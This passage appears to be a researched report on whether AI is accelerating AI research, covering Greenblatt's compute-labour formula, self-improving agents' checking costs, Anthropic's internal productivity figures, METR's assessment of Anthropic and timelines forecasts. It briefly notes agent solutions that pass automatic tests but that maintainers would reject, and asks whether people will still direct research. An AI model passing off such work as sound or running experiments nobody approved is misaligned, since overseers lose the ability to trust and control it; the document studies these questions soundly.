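Both inputs are measured as multiples of their present level. Doubling both doubles the pace of software progress, but quadrupling labour alone raises it only about 2.1 times. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to software and the rest to larger training runs, so quadrupling labour would speed up AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times. Doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole would take about 5.3 times the present labour.

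Labour here means the speed at which everyone works, including in meetings. Employing four times as many people would help less, because of the stepping-on-toes effect. Greenblatt is also unsure of the exponents and considers a labour exponent of 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible:

| Labour exponent | Pace with four times the labour | *r* needed for acceleration with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
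| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

The last column follows from the condition that *a* · *r* must be above 1. If AI does all the research labour on a fixed supply of chips, *a* equals the exponent on labour, 0.55, so the returns parameter *r* must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. In the earlier example *r* is 1.2, so even full automation does not meet the condition. Each doubling takes about 1.2 times as long as the last, and the ten doublings take 28 years instead of 6.3.

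Of the central estimates of *r* in the last section, only Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models is above the threshold of 1.8. The comparison is rough because the threshold applies to labour and compute combined, while some of the estimates count only staff.

AI researchers also run on chips, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power. If a company has a fixed number of chips for research, progress under the formula is fastest when 55% of them run AI researchers and 45% run experiments. Companies started far from that split, when people still did nearly all the thinking. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10%. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

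### How easily labour replaces computing power

Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold. Beyond that, much depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing power. If companies respond by using twice as much computing power per researcher, σ is 1. If they keep the amount per researcher the same, because each researcher needs a fixed number of experiments, σ is 0.

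A more general formula includes the elasticity. With labour *L*, R&D compute *K* and the same weights as before, research input is

*R* = (0.55 · *L*^ρ + 0.45 · *K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes Greenblatt's formula. The table shows how many times research input rises if labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
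|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 45 | None |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | 318 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is 0.5, a shortage of experiments soon limits progress, and another million researchers add almost nothing. If it is 2, researchers keep finding ways to learn as much from less computing power. The limit can be high even when the elasticity is low. If research today is short of people rather than computing power, so that computing power has a weight of only 0.1, the limit at an elasticity of 0.5 is 10 times today's research output.

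Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means for a fully automated laboratory with fixed chips. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, much as it would if experiments needed no chips. If the elasticity is exactly 1, *r* must clear a higher threshold, as in Greenblatt's formula. If it is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if improvements get easier to find as software gets better, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

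One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between staff and computing power from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on each between 2014 and 2024. The basic version of its model gave 2.58. At that value, staff and computing power are very good substitutes: if wages double relative to the price of computing power, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee.

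The other version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Some ideas may work only at that scale, in which case useful experiments become more expensive as models grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

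The results disagree because the price of a unit of computing power fell sharply relative to wages, while the price of a frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages because models grew so fast. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing and a shrinking share on staff. If computing is priced by the unit, this shift means that companies were using it in place of staff as it became cheaper. If it is priced by the experiment, companies were spending a larger share on something that had become more expensive, probably because they had no good alternative.

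Neither estimate is strong. Both rest on only 27 yearly observations from the four companies, and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of nine times training compute for the same company and year. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the elasticity, but a change in the true ratio over time would. Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is particularly sensitive to such a change, because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier-size experiments a company could run never changed.

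No later work has settled the matter. In September 2026 Whitfill, Wu, Cunningham and six others still described their findings as inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, called the evidence mixed that month in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Companies could instead ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both, which would be much cheaper.

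### Getting more from each experiment

Those who doubt that computing power will be a hard limit expect AI researchers to use it better, for example by running smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted the full-size result, a company could run a thousand times as many tests. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models.

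In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a single improvement of this kind raises the pace of progress without changing whether it accelerates. Changing that would require the predictions to keep getting better. Small experiments would also underrate changes that have a greater effect in larger training runs, and Epoch AI reports that a handful of such changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. Small experiments can overrate other changes. ASI-Arch's best small design, for example, lost most of its lead in a larger model.

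Another way is to choose experiments better. An AI system that picks experiments twice as informative gets twice as much research from the same chips. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, estimates that AI systems' research taste doubles with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about 15% per point, almost exactly the rate Cunningham and colleagues calculate is needed for progress to keep its pace.

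Whether progress can sustain itself depends on how the budget is split. In a fully automated laboratory, almost any split between experiments and AI researchers would work, provided that each point on the index also made the AI researchers at least 21% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues give a range of roughly 15–30% for that figure. If a third of the budget still went to people, whose work doesn't improve with each new model, the figure would have to be in the upper half of that range, and progress couldn't sustain itself if experiments took more than about 30% of spending. These results assume that doubling taste on a test would double the value of experiments in a real laboratory, which is uncertain.

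More efficient code helps too, but perhaps less than it seems. If training becomes twice as efficient, a team can run twice as many experiments on models as capable as last year's. But the company can also train a more capable final model with the same chips. If experiments need correspondingly more capable models to be useful, each one still takes as much computing power as before, so the team can't run more of them.

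### Waiting for training runs

A new model has to finish training before it can help with research, and Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more. Suppose each generation takes nine months of research and then a three-month training run. If AI makes the research ten times faster, a generation takes 3.9 months instead of 12, so the pace roughly triples. If the research took no time at all, each generation would still need three months of training, so the pace could at most quadruple.

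A company can shorten a training run by training more efficiently. On the same chips, a one-month run does a third as much computation as a three-month run, so the software has to be three times as efficient to reach the same capability. Software efficiency has recently improved about threefold a year, so this takes about a year of improvements, which the company could otherwise have used to train a better model.

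An automated laboratory can also avoid a new training run by repeatedly improving the same model with more reinforcement learning or a better harness. A lesson about harnesses can therefore be used in the next round of improvement within days, unlike a lesson about the attention gates described earlier. Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how far these workarounds can go, and there is no direct evidence on how much the time spent on training would slow such a laboratory.

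### The cost of checking

Smaller improvements take larger tests to detect. Suppose an agent solves about half of its tasks. To tell a 10-percentage-point improvement from chance, a team needs to try the old and new versions on roughly 200 tasks each. A 1-point improvement requires about 20,000 tasks each, because detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as much data. Trying both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but they still grow as improvements get smaller.

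In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how many tokens checking uses in agents that improve as they work. They gave each agent 105 software repository tasks and 89 command-line tasks, first with one language model and then with another. The models' weights stayed fixed, but most of the agents could revise their notes, skills or harnesses between tasks. The "RSI tax" is the number of tokens an agent uses to improve itself rather than to do the tasks.

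| Agent | Tasks solved | Total tokens (millions) | Checking as a share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5% | 932 | |
| Simple notes | 59.2% | 951 | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | 57.1% | 2,553 | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | 55.4% | 3,036 | 78.1% |
| RRSI | 54.9% | 2,727 | 93.6% |

Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the agent's harness, and EvoSkill builds a collection of reusable skills. All three test new versions on earlier tasks before adopting them. The simple agent kept one short note, revised it after recent failures, and used the new version without testing it. It solved at least as many tasks as the other three in every setting, with about a third of the tokens. Skipping the tests was not enough by itself, since another agent that stored a memory after each task and also skipped testing solved only 53.6% of tasks.

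On one set of 89 command-line tasks, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had, compared with 182 million on the tasks themselves. A search that uses many tokens can still save tokens overall if the agent goes on to do enough work. The Meta-Harness agent used 30 million fewer tokens than the simple agent on the same tasks, but it had used 578 million to improve itself. At that rate, it would have needed to do about 1,700 tasks to save as many tokens as it had used on improvement.

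Zhang and colleagues tested the command-line tasks in only one order and call for repeated runs, so the differences in accuracy could partly be due to chance. Token counts also overstate the cost in money, because about 98% of the tax for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill was input tokens, which model providers usually charge less for than output tokens.

The study doesn't cover training new models, which has different resource requirements. Checking a new network design means training a model with it, so each check is itself an experiment and uses the same scarce chips. A separate limit is the time people need to review what agents produce.

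Agents may not need some of the tests. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese survey of recursive self-improvement, describes ELITE, a system from November 2026 that compares the code of several variants of an agent and merges the features that fit together, without using the variants' scores to choose among them. The final agent solved 85.6% of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 88.3% for a similar system called HGM. ELITE's search took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's and a third as long as HGM's. It still took an outside test to show that the final agent was better.

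### Chips, power and construction

AI researchers can write faster code and design cheaper tests within days, but the factories and data centres that new chips need take years to build. Cunningham and colleagues add that shortages of electricity or capital, or slow economic growth, could limit the future supply of computing power.

The supply of computing power is still growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold increase in R&D compute raises the pace of research by 87% if labour stays the same.

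More productive researchers also give a company a reason to buy more chips, because four times the labour makes each additional chip about 2.1 times as useful. Tadepalli uses this argument to dispute how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from AI itself.

Leading developers can expand their computing power for a time without waiting for new chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power is probably not used for frontier AI, so these developers can buy or rent some of it. Once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend on chip production. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so a sharp acceleration in production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

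The supply of data is also partly a physical limit. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can produce their own training data because a computer can check the answers. In biology, AI progress may have to wait for laboratory experiments, which better software can speed up only to a limited extent.

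None of these limits seems likely to stop the acceleration immediately. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR examined Anthropic's research and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have had little data for looking further ahead, but with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to publish figures on how it divides its computing power. If it keeps publishing them, changes in the share that goes to experiments could show whether experiments are becoming the main constraint.

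## What measurements inside AI companies show

In May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its software. AI's share of the work can rise a lot while its effect on productivity or the pace of progress hardly changes, and the same is true of any one of these three measures relative to the others. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's engineers had become five times as productive, or that its models were improving five times as fast.

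Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. AI now writes 80 of them, but checking those lines takes the engineer as long as writing them would have. The engineer gets no more done than before, even though AI writes 80% of the code. Labour uplift, which is researchers' productivity with AI divided by their productivity without it, is therefore 1.

The acceleration factor is how many times faster AI capability improves than it did in a stated earlier period. It can rise without AI's help, for example when a company hires more people or buys more chips. If AI's help to researchers is the only thing that changes, the acceleration factor should be smaller than the labour uplift, because research also needs chips for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula, a labour uplift of 4 speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.75.

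### Anthropic's figures on its own work

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | A few per cent, before February 2025 | More than 80% in May |
| Code added per engineer per day | 1 (level in 2024) | 8 in the second quarter |
| Claude's success on open-ended coding tasks | About 26%, six months earlier | 76% in May |
| Speedup in the training-code test | About 3 times, May 2025 | About 52 times in April |
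| Staff's median estimate of their own output with AI | | About 4 times in March |

The amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code, regardless of quality.

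Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic had put off such work when only people could do it, so the fixes were presumably worth less than four years of an engineer's time.

Another Claude model judges the open-ended tasks to produce their success rate, and automatic verdicts can be too generous. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its series of short research reports, that software maintainers would reject about half of the agents' solutions that pass the tests in a version of SWE-bench.

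The training-code test resembles a small version of the loop because Claude has to learn from its own earlier attempts. Claude rewrites a program that trains a small AI model, times the new version and tries again. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. But the original program was far from efficient. Engineers have already tuned the code that trains the largest models, so there is less to gain there.

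Two other companies have reported gains from such work on real systems, both far smaller than 52-fold. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's report that AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. It also quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a helper model, which guesses upcoming tokens for the main model to check, and that the resulting changes made text generation more than 15% more efficient. Both gains are still valuable to a company that spends billions on computing.

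In September 2026 Anthropic proposed to track directly the share of its AI research that AI performs, and published a first snapshot. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. If the extrapolation is sound, people were still leading the research in autumn 2026, although Claude was writing most of the code.

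### From lines of code to labour uplift

Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what eight times as much code implies for labour uplift. Researchers also think, write and interpret results, so eight times as much code doesn't give eight times as much research. If they spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, their code output rises by a factor *M*, and AI gives no help with anything else, a simple economic model gives

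labour uplift = *M*^β

With half their time on coding and *M* = 8, the uplift is about 2.8.

This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa varied that assumption with the elasticity of substitution, here between coding and everything else, and found that it made little difference:

| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
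|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will move their time away from coding. They could then produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for other work. If extra code is a good substitute for the other work, they will spend most of their day coding, and a modest speedup could produce the same eightfold increase.

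The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when allowed to use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, roughly the middle of that range, Anthropic's real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to around 2. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful. METR staff, for instance, have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as a single check.

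Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling. The estimate covers only AI's help with coding. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the figure of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

### Why self-estimates mislead

Anthropic's staff give higher figures. In March 2026 the company asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic finds the claim plausible but expects that the true increase was somewhat lower.

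Greenblatt of Redwood Research explains that, on one straightforward reading, an uplift of 4 means AI helps the company as much as making every technical employee four times faster would, in meetings as well as at the keyboard. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were helping that much.

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known reason to distrust such estimates. METR randomly chose which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had cut the time they needed by about 20%, but tasks took about 20% longer when AI was allowed.

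People can see how long a task took with AI, but they have to imagine how long it would have taken without it. That trial shows they can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI tools, which Anthropic's staff don't share. The models of early 2025 were also much weaker, so the trial isn't evidence that AI slows anyone down today.

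By 2026 METR could no longer repeat the trial in the same form, because developers were unwilling to work without AI. Their reluctance probably means that AI helps, but if the people who gain most refuse to give it up, a trial can measure only the others. METR instead surveyed a wide range of engineers and researchers, who estimated their own uplift at around 2x.

METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the survey's small sample and to the coarseness and framing of its questions.

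Researchers can avoid both problems by giving everyone AI and varying which model they get. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

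That is direct evidence that a successor can reduce the resources needed for the same piece of AI research, and it doesn't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity. But the trial was a pilot with only one task, of a kind that models are unusually good at. It also doesn't show recursive gain in Sunehag's sense, because both models had the same target.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

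The most important question for the loop is whether the models are improving faster, and labour uplift is only indirect evidence of this. On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of whether Anthropic's models are improving faster, based on far more internal data than outsiders normally see.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, working the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time posts. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that they worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR kept control of its methods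 and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. It could place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees got access.

Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period, so Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices in the analysis matter at least as much:

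| Analysis | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The earlier Anthropic scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

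It is also unclear whether the pace changed or the scores jumped once. Among public models, a single large improvement with Claude Mythos could explain much of the rise. The unreleased models make that less likely, because they continue the steeper trend. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph with a one-time jump for Mythos and a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, and found that this also fitted well. On that reading there is still a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one.

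Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times. They based this on benchmarks and internal evidence. METR says that Anthropic redacted, from the public version, most of the evidence that had the greatest influence on METR's conclusions. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

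Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. Bot Mutiny lists some reasons for caution that METR disclosed. A company can refuse future access to an evaluator that criticises it. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

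Small differences in the estimate matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling. In the public version of an August document, the company said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public data give a range of 1.1 to 2.9, which is too wide to show whether the speedup is above or below 2.

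### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it. The pace had risen by 0.9, to 1.9, so a simple reading is that AI added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher said that people used to skip an experiment if it took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

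AI progress has nearly doubled in pace before, with little help from AI. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best scores on its index rose about 90% faster than before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with more reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. At the time, Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. A new training method can evidently produce an acceleration as large as the one METR measured.

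Kwa's method gives a rough check on how much AI contributed. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, which implies a labour uplift of about 1.6. By Greenblatt's formula, that uplift would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast. By the second quarter of 2026, code per person had risen eightfold, which implies an uplift of 2.8 and progress about 1.5 times as fast. Help with coding could therefore explain only a small part of a near-doubling in the pace of progress in late 2025 and a little over half of it by the spring. This fits METR's view that other causes played a large role at first.

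Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, reasoned in the opposite direction in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), asking how much labour uplift would be needed to double the pace of progress. Capability also grows through larger training runs, so software progress would have to be two to three times as fast to double the total. Software progress depends on experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, the labour uplift has to be the square of that, or about four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining the pace requires still more uplift. Cotra estimated that an uplift of perhaps 10 would be needed, with wide uncertainty.

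In informal emoji-reaction polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate, thinking on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people who overestimate their speed could arrive at the same figure by coincidence. An uplift of 10 is also far above Kwa's 2.5 for the spring. Either labour uplift rose very quickly in the following months, or AI's help to researchers accounts for less of the acceleration than Cotra assumes.

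Tadepalli proposes another cause of the acceleration, the chips that Anthropic uses for experiments (R&D compute). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but training compute is separate from R&D compute. More productive researchers give the company a reason to increase R&D compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

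If AI doubles the effective labour of the research staff and the company doubles R&D compute in response, software progress also doubles under Greenblatt's formula. Labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, applies this split to the 80% in METR's guess, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to R&D compute. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

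The split depends on how easily Anthropic can get more chips. If each additional chip costs about the same, the company should increase R&D compute in step with labour uplift. If the cost rises steeply, perhaps because researchers have to take chips away from paying customers, it should add less, and AI deserves more of the credit. For AI's share to reach 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling. Tadepalli finds it hard to believe that Anthropic was simply slow to move chips to research, because it would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year.

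Tadepalli's argument exposes a gap in the public reasoning, but it relies on an inference about what a sensible company would have done, without data on what Anthropic did. R&D compute was also growing before October 2025, so it could explain faster progress only if its growth sped up. Figures for R&D compute before and after that date would settle much of the dispute.

If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused the part of the acceleration that came from those chips. Separating this indirect effect from the direct one matters most if chips run short, because AI could then still make researchers faster, but the company would lose the extra experiments that have been adding to the acceleration.

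For now, AI mainly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it might soon.

### Public discoveries and earlier designs

If AI were speeding up research in general, the public record should show discoveries coming faster. In August 2026 METR checked whether the pace of discovery had changed in security, mathematics and algorithm optimisation.

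| Public record | Before 2026 | 2026 | AI's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws reported in cURL | 9 in 2025 | 36 by June 24 | 15 of the 36 |
| Security flaws reported in OpenSSL | 6 in 2025 | 39 by August 5 | 18 of the 39 |
| New combinatorics papers | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July | Unknown |
| Strength of Stockfish | About 50 Elo a year since 2013 | No acceleration | One change, which made it 0.6% faster |
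| NanoGPT speedrun | Regular records since September 2025 | Unclear | Five contributions |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Record of 2.59 seconds | About 23% faster | The latest acknowledged record |

The discovery of security flaws in widely used programs such as cURL and OpenSSL had sped up sharply. Mathematics had probably sped up too, though more papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge, and the study came before the Navier–Stokes proof in September. Optimisation had not clearly accelerated in any of the seven records that METR examined, which included data compression, two measures of progress on a common type of planning problem, and the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices.

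METR found this puzzling, because language models had recently done well on individual optimisation problems. One explanation is that people have spent much more on AI searches for security flaws than on optimisation. Optimisation may also be harder for AI, or the data may be worse. Most importantly for AI research, companies may be keeping their advances secret. A company that finds a cheaper way to train models has good reason not to publish it, so the public record could stay flat while progress inside the companies speeds up. Anthropic has also limited how much the public version of Fable 5 will help with developing frontier language models, which may hold back outsiders.

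The two speedruns come closest to a public measure of learning from earlier AI designs, because each new record usually builds on published ones. Training time on the NanoGPT task has fallen about 700-fold since 2019. Known AI contributions account for a fairly small share of that reduction, although some entrants may have used AI without saying so. An AI system set the latest acknowledged record in the CIFAR-10 contest, a similar race to train a network that recognises small pictures, but the improvement was not unusually large by past standards.

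Most of the figures from inside companies concern AI assistance in general. Claude's share of the code, the staff surveys and Kwa's estimate would look the same whether researchers were drawing lessons from earlier models or trying ideas at random with faster tools. The researcher who described trying more ideas may not have been running better-informed experiments. The training-code test and the METR trial with Fable 5 involve improving an existing program, but each covers a single task and produces no lessons for the next model.

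The benchmark scores measure the combined result of all the work. They support the premise that companies are building better successors, and METR's judgement supports the premise that those successors make further research more productive. This evidence does little to show how much the companies learned by studying earlier solutions. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that might help, but Anthropic redacted them.

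A company could measure this kind of improvement more directly by tracing where the changes in its latest model came from, as the ASI-Arch team did when it sorted the ideas in its designs by origin. The company could also record whether a person or an AI system noticed the lesson behind each change, and how much computing power the team saved by knowing it.

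## Forecasts of how fast the loop will run

Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, six forecasters predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave METR's findings as their biggest single reason. Within two weeks, Tadepalli (2026) replied in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that people were changing their minds too quickly. The two posts partly address different questions, since Lifland and colleagues were most confident about AI research, while Tadepalli mainly doubted that superintelligence (AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every intellectual task) would follow so soon.

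Forecasts about the loop often mix four questions: when AI will do most AI research, how much faster progress will be before and after that, how long the speedup will last, and whether people will still direct the work. The answer to one doesn't determine the others. For example, AI could do nearly all the research by 2028 but only double the pace of progress, because experiments would still need scarce chips.

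Many forecasts also use milestones that nobody can observe. For example, Lifland and colleagues define a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it. No company is likely to run that experiment. The versions below could be settled with data that companies or testers could collect:

| Question | Measure | Threshold | Deadline |
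|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI do most AI research? | A private sample of a leading company's research tasks from 2025, weighted by the hours people spent on them | AI completes 90% of the hours, as judged by outside evaluators | End of 2027 |
| How much will progress speed up? | The best score by any developer on a fixed version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | Over 12 months, it rises three times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 | End of 2028 |
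| How long will the speedup last? | The same index over the next 12 months | It rises at least as fast again | End of 2029 |
| Will people still direct the work? | A leading company's records of who approved each experiment | More than half of R&D compute goes to experiments that no person approved individually | March 2028 |

Fixing the sample of tasks matters because AI also does work that nobody would have done by hand, and counting that work would inflate AI's share. Using scores from all developers avoids mistaking one company's catching up for a general acceleration. Two of the questions can be answered only if a company opens its records, as Anthropic did for METR.

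### When AI will do most of the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a series of revisions that show how quickly such dates can change. Its best-known work is the scenario *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

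The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then moved the forecast for full coding automation three to five years later. The forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier, citing faster growth in METR's time horizons and the strength of Claude Opus 4.6.

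| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding automation, then superintelligence | Most likely year: 2027 |
| December 2025 | Coding automation | Three to five years later than in the previous model |
| April 2026 | Coding automation | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
| August 2026 | Coding automation | Medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
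| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, according to all the authors |

The August medians are very uncertain. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that coding automation would come between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

The August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), includes a simple model that shows where such dates come from. It needs only three numbers: how many times faster AI makes coding today (*u*), how fast it would make coding at full automation (*U*), and how many months the gain above 1 takes to double (*D*). The wait is then

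months to automation = *D* · log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present speedup of 2, a final speedup of 20 and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the speedup minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so coding automation arrives in May 2028. Changing only the doubling time, to ten months, moves the date to March 2030, which is roughly Lifland's median, though both forecasters also used other methods.

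In November the group applied several methods to the date of a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
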